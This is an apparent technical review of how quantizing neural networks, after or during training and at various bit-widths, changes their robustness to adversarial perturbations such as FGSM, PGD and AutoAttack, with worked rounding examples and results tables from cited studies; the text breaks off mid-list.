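# How the quantization pipeline changes the adversarial robustness of neural networks

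## Quantization, adversarial attacks and the stages of the pipeline

Quantization replaces the high-precision numbers inside a neural network with values from a small fixed grid, usually integers of a few bits multiplied by a common scale. Engineers use it to fit networks onto phones, cars and other devices with little memory and power. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory for those numbers by a factor of 4 and the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16, according to *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021). An attacker can often make a neural network misidentify the object in a photograph by making carefully chosen changes to the pixels that are too small to notice. Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to keep giving the right answer under such changes.

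Researchers disagree about whether quantization makes networks more or less robust to adversarial attacks. Lin, Gan and Han argued in 2019 that quantized networks amplify errors and so become easier to fool, according to Li, Meng and colleagues in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (2024). *Breaking TinyML* (2026) reviews work by Costa and colleagues, who found that quantization made 8-bit networks on small devices harder to fool with some attacks. Results can also differ within a single benchmark. In *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025), which covers language models that write code, the quantized model was more robust in 51.59% of cases and the original in 42.86%.

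Li and colleagues attribute the studies' differing results to whether and when each study used robust optimisation, meaning any training step intended to make the network resist perturbed inputs. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how networks are quantized and attacked.

### The quantizer

Most quantizers are uniform, which means that neighbouring grid points all lie the same distance apart. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Low-bit Model Quantization for Deep Neural Networks*, still describe this as the most common and efficient choice, since standard processors gain little from unevenly spaced grids. Three numbers define a uniform quantizer: the bit-width $b$, the scale $s$ (the distance between grid points) and the zero-point $z$ (the integer that stands for a real zero). Nagel and colleagues write the whole operation as

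$$\hat{x} = s\left[\mathrm{clamp}\left(\left\lfloor \frac{x}{s} \right\rceil + z;\; 0,\; 2^b-1\right) - z\right].$$

Quantization divides $x$ by the scale $s$, rounds to the nearest integer, adds the zero-point $z$, and clamps the result to the integers that $b$ bits can hold. The device stores that integer. Subtracting $z$ and multiplying by $s$ gives an approximation of $x$.

Quantizing the value 0.73 in a layer whose values run from −1 to 2 requires a scale. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) defines the scale as the width of the range, here 3, divided by one less than the number of levels.

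- At 8 bits there are 256 levels, so $s = 3/255 \approx 0.0118$ and $z = 85$. Then 0.73 divided by $s$ is 62.05, which rounds to 62. The device stores 62 + 85 = 147, and the network computes with 62 × 3/255 ≈ 0.7294. The error is about 0.0006.
- At 4 bits there are 16 levels, so $s = 3/15 = 0.2$ and $z = 5$. Now 0.73 divided by $s$ is 3.65, which rounds to 4. The device stores 9, and the network computes with 0.8. The error is 0.07, more than a hundred times larger.

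Rounding moves a value inside the range by at most half a step, which here is about 0.006 at 8 bits and 0.1 at 4 bits. Values outside the range have a different error, called clipping. The clamp sets them to the nearest end of the grid, so 2.6 becomes 2.0 at either bit-width.

The zero-point lets the grid represent zero exactly, which matters because networks routinely pad images with zeros and set negative activations to zero. Krishnamoorthi explains in *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* (2018) that a range that doesn't include zero must be extended until it does. Values between 2.1 and 3.5 therefore get a grid from 0 to 3.5, and more than half of it goes unused.

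Choosing the quantization range involves a trade-off between clipping error and rounding error. A range wide enough to avoid clipping spaces the grid points far apart, and a single outlier can make that range much wider. Nagel and colleagues tested different ways of setting the range by quantizing only the activations of ResNet18, a standard image classifier that scores 69.68% on the ImageNet benchmark at full precision. At 8 bits, every method gave about 69.6%. At 4 bits, accuracy varied so much with the method that the bit width alone doesn't adequately describe the quantized network. Covering the full range gave 18.82%, minimising the squared error gave 31.40%, and a variant that treated the last layer separately gave 59.07%.

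### Weights and activations

A network contains two sorts of numbers worth quantizing. Weights are the parameters that training sets. Activations are the intermediate values that the network computes afresh for each input. Each gets its own scale, and for a simple quantizer with zero-point 0 the output of a layer becomes

$$\sum_m \hat{W}_{n,m}\,\hat{x}_m = s_w s_x \sum_m W^{\text{int}}_{n,m}\, x^{\text{int}}_m .$$

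Both scales factor out of the sum, so the multiplications inside it use only integers and take little compute. The hardware adds up the products at higher precision, typically 32 bits, then rounds the result to a few bits for the next layer. The shorthand A4W4 means 4-bit activations and 4-bit weights, and A32W32 means full precision.

An engineer can read the range of the weights directly from the finished network, but the range of the activations depends on the inputs. The engineer can estimate it by running sample data through the network, or the device can recompute it for every input, which takes time. The timing of the rounding also matters for attacks. Rounding the weights happens once, before any attack, and produces a slightly different but fixed network. The network rounds its activations while it processes the attacker's image, so the attacker's changes to that image go through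 the rounding at each layer.

Accuracy also depends on how many weights share a scale. The simplest hardware uses one scale for a whole array of weights, while per-channel quantization gives each output channel of a layer its own. MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones, has channels with very different ranges. Nagel and colleagues found that 8-bit quantization reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 71.72% to 0.12% with one scale per array, but only to 70.65% with per-channel scales.

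### Quantizing after training or during it

Post-training quantization (PTQ) quantizes a trained network with little or no further training. Nagel and colleagues say that calibration usually uses 500 to 1,000 unlabeled images. PTQ tends to work well at 8 bits, where the accuracy of their ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet18, fell from 76.07% to 75.87%. Quantizing both weights and activations to 4 bits is much harder. ResNet18's accuracy was only 9.62% when they set the quantization ranges and did nothing else.

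Quantization-aware training (QAT) trains or fine-tunes the network with rounding applied. The same ResNet18 recovered to 68.41% after 20 passes over the training data. QAT requires a training run with labeled data and a good deal of computing time.

Jacob and colleagues described the standard method. The training program keeps every weight in floating point, rounds a copy for the forward pass, computes the loss from the rounded network, and updates the unrounded weights. On the 4-bit grid above, a stored weight of 0.73 rounds to 0.8. Lowering it to 0.72 does not change the network's output, but small steps add up in the stored value, and once it drops below 0.7, the rounded weight becomes 0.6.

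The recipe has one obvious hole. Gradient descent needs the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, and rounding is a staircase: flat almost everywhere, so its derivative is zero, and undefined at the jumps. The straight-through estimator (STE) gets around this by pretending that rounding is the identity. For values within the quantizer's range it sets

$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial x} = 1,$$

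and for clipped values it sets the derivative to 0. Spallanzani, Leonardi and Benini (2022), in *Training Quantised Neural Networks With STE Variants*, put it as using different functions in the two passes, a staircase for computing the output and something smoother for computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is not the true one, but it trains networks well enough to have become the standard solution.

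The distinction between PTQ and QAT has become less clear in practice. Liu and colleagues note that many newer PTQ methods also use the STE to tune scales, and that some adjust the weights as well. For robustness, the relevant questions are whether a method updates the weights and, if so, on what data.

### Attacks within a budget

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, define adversarial examples as inputs that carry a small but deliberately worst-case perturbation and that the model gets wrong. "Small" needs a definition, and most of this literature uses the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value in the image. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ may add any perturbation $\delta$ with

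$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

Digital images usually store each value as one of 256 levels, so budgets come in units of 1/255. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$ the attacker may move every value in the image by up to 8 levels at once. Li and colleagues call budgets up to 2/255 "weaker" attacks and use "normal" for those up to 8/255. (The 8-bit format of the image has nothing to do with the bit-width of the network. A 2-bit network still receives images with 256 levels.)

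Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such small changes can do damage. A single unit multiplies $n$ inputs by weights of average size $m$ and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so an $\varepsilon$ of 8/255 can shift the sum by about $96m$. The same limit on each pixel allows a larger total shift in larger images.

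The same reasoning gives a fast attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the image $x$, whose true label is $y$, and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. With $x^t$ for the image after $t$ steps, the update is

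$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ projects back into it. For the L-infinity norm, the projection clips the change in each pixel to the budget. With a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2, a pixel at level 100 might rise to 102, 104, 106 and 108. If the next step would take it to 110, the projection returns it to 108. A number after the attack's name is the number of steps, so PGD-20 takes 20 steps.

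Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is an upper bound on the network's true robustness within that budget, because an attack such as PGD may miss adversarial examples that exist. Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD misses little. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but their evidence came from ordinary networks with usable gradients. With quantized activations, the true gradient is zero almost everywhere, so an attack that follows it cannot make progress. This is one form of gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make a network look robust when it is not.

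One answer to weak testing is to run several different attacks and count an image as safe only if it survives them all. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack on this principle in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It has four parts:

- APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on the usual cross-entropy loss.
- APGD again, aimed at each of nine wrong classes, on the DLR loss, which compares the network's raw class scores in a way that rescaling them does not affect.
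- FAB, also aimed at nine wrong classes, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
- Square Attack, a random search that changes square patches of the image and keeps whatever helps, with up to 5,000 queries to the network.

Li and colleagues present AutoAttack as their black-box test, a check on whether apparent robustness comes from misleading gradients. But three of AutoAttack's four attacks need gradients. Only Square Attack is black-box, because it needs just the network's output scores.

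More generally, attacks differ in what the attacker can access. A white-box attacker knows the weights and can compute gradients. FGSM, PGD and the three gradient-based parts of AutoAttack are white-box attacks. A query-based attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, so it matters how much the outputs reveal. *Breaking TinyML* reports that Costa and colleagues gave some attacks the full confidence scores and others only the predicted label.

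In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts adversarial examples on a substitute network, without using the target, and these often fool the target too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one digit classifier normally and another on adversarial examples. The normal classifier misclassified 40.9% of the images crafted against the adversarially trained one, which misclassified 19.6% of the images crafted against the normal one. The substitute can also be a copy of the target. Khaled, Gohring de Magalhães and Nicolescu (2025), in *DivQAT*, describe attackers who query a quantized network on a device, train an imitation on its outputs and use the imitation to craft adversarial examples.

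### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train on the attacks. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a problem with two nested parts. For a training set of $N$ images $x_j$ with labels $y_j$, it reads

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x_j+\delta,\, y_j).$$

The inner maximisation finds the worst perturbation of each training image for the current weights. The outer minimisation changes the weights to reduce the average loss on those perturbed images. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each batch and then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images. PGD-7 adds seven backward passes to each weight update.

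Li and colleagues measured the effect of adversarial training on a full-precision ResNet20, a small classifier, using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. After normal training, the network classified 92.15% of clean test images correctly, but none under PGD at 8/255. After adversarial training, it classified 77.06% of clean images correctly and 46.43% under attack. The fifteen-point drop in clean accuracy is large, and a quantized network loses further accuracy because of its lower precision. Mądry and colleagues also found that robust networks need considerably more capacity than ordinary ones. It is less clear whether reducing the number of bits reduces capacity, although Li and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for some of the losses they saw at low bit-widths.

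### The two stages, and where robust optimisation enters

Li and colleagues divide the process of producing a quantized network into a preparation stage and a quantization stage. Researchers have to make choices at each stage, whether or not they report them.

| Stage | Choice | Options | Entry point for robust optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Starting weights | Random, non-robust (normal training) or robust (adversarial training) | Yes: adversarial training of the full-precision network |
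| Preparation | Data | A small calibration set, or some or all of the training set | No |
| Quantization | Method | PTQ or QAT | Only QAT has a full training phase to hold it |
| Quantization | What to quantize | Weights, activations or both | No |
| Quantization | Bit-width | For example A8W8, A4W4 or A2W2 | No |
| Quantization | Training objective, for QAT | Clean examples, adversarial training, or distillation from a robust teacher | Yes: during the training itself |

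Robust initialisation means starting from the weights of an adversarially trained network. In this scheme, it is the only option for PTQ, which has no training phase of its own. QAT allows several others. Vanilla QAT trains only on clean examples, whatever the starting weights. Adversarial QAT runs PGD against the quantized network at every step and trains on the resulting examples. Distillation trains the quantized network to imitate a robust full-precision teacher, which avoids the computation needed to generate adversarial examples during training. QAT can also include a penalty on how strongly the network reacts to small changes in its input.

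Combining three kinds of starting weights with four methods (PTQ and the three kinds of QAT) gives twelve routes, or eleven without PTQ from random weights, which is not useful because it rounds an untrained network. Each route can be used at several bit-widths. Even at the same bit-width, two papers can both report that they "quantized a network to 4 bits and attacked it" after following quite different procedures.

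Other work suggests entry points that the scheme does not list. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (Song, Ranjan and Li, 2021) brings robustness into the choice of grid itself. It chooses the quantizer's settings layer by layer using the Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much a function's output can change for a given change in its input. *Recti-Q* (2026) adds a repair step after quantization and leaves the quantized network frozen. It targets unfamiliar or degraded images rather than adversarial ones, but the reason for it applies to both. Robust versions of QAT and distillation typically need the full training data and a compute-intensive retraining run, and people choose PTQ mostly to avoid these.

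Li and colleagues tested only ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, training for 60 epochs when fine-tuning an existing network and 200 when starting from scratch. For PTQ they used PWLQ, which divides the range into segments and places grid points more densely where most values lie. For QAT they used PACT, which learns where to clip the activations. PTQ and QAT therefore differ in both grid and training in this study, and a gap between their results could come from either. Comparisons within the same method, such as between robust and non-robust starting weights under QAT, do not have this problem.

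## What rounding alone does to a perturbation

Rounding an activation can erase a small change to it or enlarge that change several times over, depending on where the activation lies between two grid points. A network has thousands of activations, so the effect on an attack depends on how many changes vanish, how many grow, and whether the growth helps the attacker. In experiments without any robust optimisation, results vary with the perturbation budget, and at least one well-known result comes from an attack too weak to support it.

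### Absorption and amplification

Many compact networks use the activation function ReLU6, which sets negative values to zero and caps everything else at 6. Quantizing the range 0 to 6 to 4 bits gives 16 grid points, separated by 15 steps of 0.4 (0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and so on). Rounding switches from one grid point to the next at the midpoints, which include 1.0 and 1.4.

Suppose that an attacker's changes to an image raise two activations by 0.05 each.

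| Activation | After the attack | Rounded, clean | Rounded, attacked | Change after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13 | 1.18 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 1.38 | 1.43 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Rounding removes the change to 1.13, so the next layer computes the same result as it would for the clean image. The change to 1.38 crosses the midpoint at 1.4, so rounding multiplies it by eight.

### The average change

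Suppose that the activations lie evenly across each step of the grid, and that an attack raises each of them by the same amount $\delta$, which is smaller than the step $\Delta$. An activation crosses a midpoint only if it started less than $\delta$ below one. Midpoints lie $\Delta$ apart, so a share $\delta/\Delta$ of the activations cross. Those move by a whole step, and the others don't move at all. The mean absolute change after rounding is therefore

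$$\frac{\delta}{\Delta}\cdot\Delta + \left(1-\frac{\delta}{\Delta}\right)\cdot 0 = \delta,$$

the same as before rounding. The root-mean-square change is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{\Delta}\cdot\Delta^2} = \sqrt{\delta\Delta},$$

which is larger than $\delta$ by a factor of $\sqrt{\Delta/\delta}$. Squaring gives a few large changes more weight than many small ones, and rounding turns many small changes into a few large ones.

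A shift larger than one step works in a similar way. If $\delta = k\Delta + r$, where $k$ is a whole number and $r$ is the remainder, every activation moves by either $k$ or $k+1$ steps. The mean change is still $\delta$, and the root-mean-square change is $\sqrt{\delta^2 + r(\Delta - r)}$. The added term is never more than $\Delta^2/4$, so it hardly matters once the shift covers several steps. For a shift of 0.05 on the range 0 to 6, the bit-width makes the following difference:

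| Bits | Step | Share of activations that move | Mean change | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.000 | 2.5% | 0.05 | 0.316 |
| 3 | 0.857 | 5.8% | 0.05 | 0.207 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 12.5% | 0.05 | 0.141 |
| 6 | 0.095 | 52.5% | 0.05 | 0.069 |
| 8 | 0.024 | 100% | 0.05 | 0.051 |

In *A Quantized Johnson Lindenstrauss Lemma*, Jacques (2013) proved a related result for whole vectors. He multiplied vectors by a random matrix, added a random offset of up to one rounding step to each entry of the result, and rounded. The sum of absolute differences between two rounded vectors then tracks the distance between the originals, with errors that shrink as the number of entries grows. Distances based on squared differences are distorted when the original vectors are close together, but less so as they move apart.

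Jacques derived this from the Comte de Buffon's 1733 problem of how likely a needle thrown onto a floor of parallel lines is to cross one of them. Here the lines are the midpoints between grid values, and the needle is the segment from the clean value to the attacked value. The expected number of crossings is proportional to the needle's length, however long it is, so rounding preserves the mean. The random offset guarantees that values fall evenly across the steps. Ordinary quantized networks add no such offset, so for them an even spread is only an assumption.

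The mean change in the activations matters more to an attacker than the root-mean-square change. Suppose 1,000 evenly spread activations feed one unit in the next layer through weights of size 1, and an attack moves each activation by 0.05 in the harmful direction. Without rounding, the unit's sum shifts by 50. With 4-bit rounding, about 125 of the activations jump by 0.4, and the sum still shifts by about 50, give or take 4 if the activations fall on the grid independently. Rounding almost triples the root-mean-square change but, on average, gives the attacker no advantage.

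### Clusters at zero and attackers who choose the direction

Real activations aren't spread evenly across the grid. Many are exactly zero, because ReLU6 sets every negative value to zero. Zero is a grid point, so on the 4-bit grid an activation at zero has to rise by 0.2 before its rounded value changes.

Suppose that 95% of the activations sit very close to zero, that the other 5% are evenly spread, and that the attack raises all of them by the same amount. After a rise of 0.05, the whole cluster still rounds to zero. The mean change after rounding is 0.0025 and the root-mean-square change is 0.032, both below 0.05. A rise of 0.25 moves the whole cluster past the midpoint, so it rounds to 0.4. The mean change is then 0.39 and the root-mean-square change 0.40, both above 0.25. Rounding therefore shrinks the perturbation when it is too small to move the cluster past the midpoint and amplifies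 it when it is large enough to do so.

An attacker who chooses the direction of the perturbation can reach that threshold with far smaller pixel changes than random noise would need. For example, a first-layer filter that covers a 3 by 3 pixel patch in three colours adds up 27 weighted inputs. If every weight has size 0.3 and each input can change by up to 8/255, an attacker who matches the sign of each weight shifts the filter's output by $27 \times 0.3 \times 8/255 \approx 0.25$. Uniform random noise within the same limit typically shifts it by about 0.03, because most of the contributions cancel. For an activation at zero, the 4-bit grid would round away the noise but amplify the attack.

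An attacker could in principle do still better by targeting activations just short of a midpoint, such as the one at 1.38, where a push of 0.02 is enough to produce a jump of 0.4. But each pixel feeds many activations, so the attacker cannot steer them separately. Attacks that follow a straight-through gradient also treat the rounding function as a straight line, so the gradient does not indicate where the midpoints lie.

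### Error amplification through the layers

In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) found that their quantized networks were easier to fool than unquantized ones. This was puzzling because rounding a network's activations ought to remove small perturbations, just as reducing the number of colour levels in an image does. Reducing colour levels was already a known defence for that reason.

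To find out why, they took 128 test images from CIFAR-10 and made adversarial versions with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. They ran both versions through a Wide ResNet, a broad image classifier 28 layers deep, and compared the activations $A$ after the first convolutional layer using the relative distance

$$D(A, A^{\text{adv}}) = \frac{\|A - A^{\text{adv}}\|_2}{\|A\|_2}.$$

Rounding both sets of activations to 3 bits reduced the distance between them for small perturbation budgets and increased it for budgets above about 3/255.

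This distance uses squared differences, so by the calculation above, rounding should enlarge small shifts the most when activations are evenly spread. But Lin and colleagues saw small shifts shrink. Their network used ReLU6, so its activations may have clustered near zero, which would explain both the shrinkage and the threshold. This is a conjecture, because the experiment didn't measure where the activations lay on the grid.

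A budget of 8/255 is small compared with the image, so most of the damage has to come from growth inside the network. Lin and colleagues measured the relative distance at the input of every convolutional layer of VGG-16, an older image classifier, and found that it grew with depth, and grew faster when the network used fewer bits. A change that grows by 20% per layer is about six times as large after ten layers. On their account, the perturbation eventually becomes large enough for rounding to enlarge it further, which they call the error amplification effect. They proposed to prevent it with a penalty that limits how much each layer can enlarge a change. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, from the same year, likewise describes experiments in which quantization could remove or enlarge a perturbation, depending on its size and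 the number of bits.

This account is weakest where it infers misclassification from distance. The relative distance measures how far the activations move but not their direction, which strongly affects whether an image is misclassified. When Lin and colleagues added random noise of up to 8/255, the full-precision Wide ResNet classified 91% of images correctly. With PGD at the same budget, it classified 1% correctly.

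### A 20-point fall under a weak attack

Lin and colleagues also trained the Wide ResNet at several activation bit-widths, on clean examples only, and attacked each version with FGSM at 8/255.

| Activation bits | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 42.0% | 9.0% |

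At 4 bits, the network lost less than one point of clean accuracy but about 20 points of accuracy under attack. VGG-16 lost 25.3 points under attack at 5 bits. These figures look like strong evidence that quantization makes networks less robust.

FGSM takes only one step, so the table measures how often a single gradient step succeeds, not how robust each network is. The full-precision network scored 39.3% under FGSM but 1% under PGD, which here took ten steps. For nearly all the images in that 39.3%, an adversarial example existed within the budget and FGSM missed it. Because the full-precision network's robust accuracy was at most 1%, quantization cannot have reduced it by 20 points. The table shows only that a single gradient step succeeds more often against the 4-bit network.

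The drop in accuracy with fewer bits is still a real finding about attacks that take little compute. Lin and colleagues saw the same trend when they crafted adversarial examples on a separately trained VGG-16, so the drop doesn't depend on gradients from the quantized networks. But transfer attacks are even weaker, and FGSM examples from VGG-16 left the full-precision Wide ResNet with 63% accuracy at 8/255. A smaller budget would have allowed a better comparison. At 2/255, the full-precision network scored 59% under FGSM and 56% under PGD with only two steps, which left some robustness that quantization could reduce.

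### Results without robust optimisation on CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues used a stronger attack, PGD-20, on their quantized ResNet20 networks. Three of their routes involve no robust optimisation: PTQ from normally trained weights, vanilla QAT from those same weights, and vanilla QAT from random weights. At 8/255, every network on these routes that converged classified at most two of the 10,000 test images correctly (0 to 0.02%). Their clean accuracy ranged from 86.99% to 92.33%.

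At a perturbation budget of 8/255, rounding makes almost no difference to robustness. The full-precision network and its 4-bit version both fail on practically every image, so a large reported difference between them is a reason to question the study's attack.

The effect is different at a perturbation size of 1/255. Li and colleagues trained networks from random weights and rounded only the activations or only the weights. Reducing activations from full precision to 2 bits raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 33.47 points, while reducing weights to 2 bits raised it by 7.31 points.

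Absorption could plausibly explain the larger gain. A 2-bit grid has three steps, so an activation at zero can rise by a sixth of the whole range without affecting the next layer. Perturbations of one pixel level may often change activations by less than that. But the grid also interferes with the attack, because PGD has to use a substitute for the gradient of a staircase with only four levels. A gain under PGD alone therefore doesn't show whether the network resists small perturbations or PGD works badly on it.

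### Why rounded weights behave differently

Weight rounding has no thresholds for the attacker's perturbation to cross. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, that rounding replaces $W$ with $W + \Delta W$, and that the attack changes the layer's input by $v$. The layer's output, before the activation function, changes by

$$(W + \Delta W)\,v = Wv + \Delta W\,v.$$

The extra term $\Delta W\,v$ grows in proportion to the perturbation and may point in a helpful or harmful direction. A small perturbation still passes through, without the absorption that protects activations near zero.

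Rounded weights also disturb the computation for clean images. Song and colleagues describe a version of error amplification in which each layer adds an error from its own rounded weights and later layers enlarge it, until the network may misclassify the image. They measure how much error a layer can add by the Lipschitz constant of $\Delta W$, which an engineer can compute from the weights alone.

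Training with rounded weights can also affect robustness by changing the network's boundaries between classes. Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, trained small networks with one hidden layer of 100 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They rounded the weights to between 1 and 10 bits during training and attacked the networks with FGSM at many strengths. For very weak attacks, more bits gave higher accuracy. Above a strength of 0.01 per pixel, fewer bits gave higher accuracy, and 1-bit weights gave the highest. They call this crossover point the critical attack strength.

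This is the reverse of the order that Lin and colleagues found for activations, where rounding helped below the threshold and hurt above it. The two results don't contradict each other, since they concern different mechanisms. Gorsline and colleagues argue that precise weights let a network draw tight boundaries between classes, which raises clean accuracy but leaves the images close to a boundary. Coarse weights force it to leave more room. Their geometric model puts the average distance from an image to the nearest boundary at

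$$\bar{\epsilon} \approx \frac{1}{2^{\,q+1/2}\; n^{3/2}},$$

where $q$ is the number of bits per weight and $n$ the number of inputs. Each bit removed doubles the distance.

The formula predicts the direction of the effect much better than its size. It assumes that the classes occupy equal, regular regions and that images fall evenly within them. For 784 pixels and 1-bit weights, it gives a distance of about 0.000016, while the critical attack strength on MNIST corresponds to a distance of 0.28. Gorsline and colleagues acknowledge that real accuracy is generally much better than their bound. They also list gradient masking as a possible reason 1-bit networks with ReLU activations did so well, and an experiment that uses only FGSM can't rule it out.

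### ImageNet at half a pixel level

*RobustMQ* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest test of vanilla QAT. It quantized four ImageNet classifiers to 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits with three QAT methods: PACT (which Li and colleagues also used), DoReFa (which clips activations to a fixed range) and LSQ (which learns the step size). For each classifier, all versions started from the same normally trained network. Twelve of the 48 quantized networks failed to converge, including most of the 2-bit ones.

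The benchmark applies FGSM and AutoAttack with L-infinity budgets, and PGD with L-infinity, L1 and L2 budgets. Each attack has a small, a medium and a large budget. Accuracy fell to almost zero at the medium and large budgets, much as it did for Li and colleagues at 8/255, so Xiao and colleagues mainly compare the networks at the small budget. For FGSM and L-infinity PGD, the small budget is 0.5/255, or half a pixel level.

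PACT converged at 4 bits and above on all four classifiers. Each cell below gives accuracy under L-infinity PGD at 0.5/255, followed by worst-case accuracy, which counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack, each at its small budget.

| Classifier | 4-bit | 6-bit | 8-bit | Full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 25.06 / 4.03 | 17.12 / 1.94 | 13.09 / 1.50 | 13.96 / 1.30 |
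| ResNet50 | 44.30 / 13.71 | 33.10 / 7.78 | 27.84 / 6.21 | 25.28 / 3.01 |
| RegNetX600M | 34.82 / 6.21 | 20.91 / 1.91 | 14.85 / 1.37 | 13.15 / 0.83 |
| MobileNetV2 | 36.06 / 6.73 | 15.68 / 1.03 | 12.29 / 0.79 | 8.80 / 0.32 |

Accuracy under PGD rises as the number of bits falls, and at 4 bits the gain over full precision is between 11 and 27 points. Clean accuracy barely changes: the largest loss at 4 bits is 2.21 points, on MobileNetV2. This agrees with what Li and colleagues found at 1/255 on a much smaller network. (They nonetheless cite RobustMQ as a study in which robustness deteriorates with fewer bits, which is the opposite of its result for adversarial attacks.)

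Most of the gain disappears in the worst-case figures, where the 4-bit networks lead by only 3 to 11 points at a tiny perturbation budget. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a network facing more attacks has more chances to fail. But Xiao and colleagues note that LSQ does better than the other methods under FGSM and PGD and worse under AutoAttack. The 4-bit MobileNetV2 trained with LSQ scored 38.84% under PGD, ahead of PACT, but only 5.39% in the worst case, behind PACT. Some of the apparent robustness to PGD therefore depends on the choice of attack.

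Low-bit networks are less accurate than full-precision ones on images with common corruptions such as noise, blur or fog. ResNet18's average accuracy over 15 kinds of corruption was 32.78% at full precision, 30.88% with 4-bit DoReFa and 23.30% with 2-bit DoReFa. The 2-bit network started with lower clean accuracy and also lost a larger share of it, 62.61% against 53.87% for the full-precision network. Under PGD at 0.5/255, however, the same 2-bit network scored 26.61%, nearly twice the full-precision figure. *Recti-Q* found a similar loss on corrupted and unfamiliar images after 4-bit PTQ, even though clean accuracy hardly fell. The 2-bit network may do better only under PGD because rounding can absorb small perturbations, while heavy noise or fog changes pixels by far more than half a level.

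### Recent measurements at 8 bits

The gains from low bit-widths mostly disappear at 8 bits. In the ImageNet results above, 8-bit PACT changed accuracy under PGD by between −0.9 and 3.5 points.

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, found even smaller differences in two networks that read brain signals. The networks used scalp-electrode recordings from nine people to recognise which of four movements a person was imagining. PGD took 20 steps from each of five random starting points, with a budget of 0.005 on the standardised signal. Under this attack, EEGNet scored 22.83% at full precision, 22.57% after 8-bit PTQ and 22.52% after vanilla 8-bit QAT. ShallowConvNet scored 42.39% at full precision and 42.08% after PTQ. Clean accuracy stayed at about 57% throughout.

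Weak attacks probably don't explain these results. In a pilot run, PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps gave the same accuracy. Adversarial examples crafted on the full-precision EEGNet reduced the PTQ version's accuracy to 22.78%, almost the same as attacking it directly, and the gradients of the two versions pointed in almost the same direction. Rehman and Shafique also ran the PTQ networks on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for embedded devices, rather than only simulating the rounding. Accuracy under attack differed from the simulated accuracy by 0.19 points for EEGNet and 0.54 for ShallowConvNet, although the device still ran some operations at full precision.

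Results are less uniform for models that read DNA sequences. *GenoArmory* (2025) compared attacks on original models and on versions with 8-bit weights and activations, and the attacks succeeded less often on the quantized versions. The difference was large for the DNABERT-2 family of models and minimal for the NT1 family. Attacks also succeeded more often with OutEffHop, a quantization method that removes outliers, than with conventional quantization, so even at 8 bits, the bit-width alone doesn't predict the effect on robustness.

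## Why attacks can fail on quantized networks that are not robust

PGD can fail on an image because no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget, or because the search missed one by following an unreliable gradient. Rounding can make the gradient unreliable without removing the adversarial examples, so a quantized network can score well under PGD and still be easy to fool.

### Gradients through a staircase

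PGD computes its gradient with the chain rule, which multiplies the derivatives of the operations along each path from the image to the loss. If the network rounds all the activations in a layer, every path includes a rounding operation, whose derivative is zero, so the whole gradient is zero. The sign of zero is also zero, so none of PGD-20's 20 steps moves the image from its starting point.

An attacker can instead estimate the slope by nudging a value up and down by a small amount $h$ and dividing the difference between the two results by $2h$. On the 4-bit ReLU6 grid, whose points lie 0.4 apart, $h = 0.01$ gives very different estimates for different activations.

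- At 1.13, both 1.12 and 1.14 round to 1.2, so the estimated slope is 0.
- At 1.395, the lower value rounds to 1.2 and the upper one to 1.6, so the estimate is 0.4/0.02 = 20.

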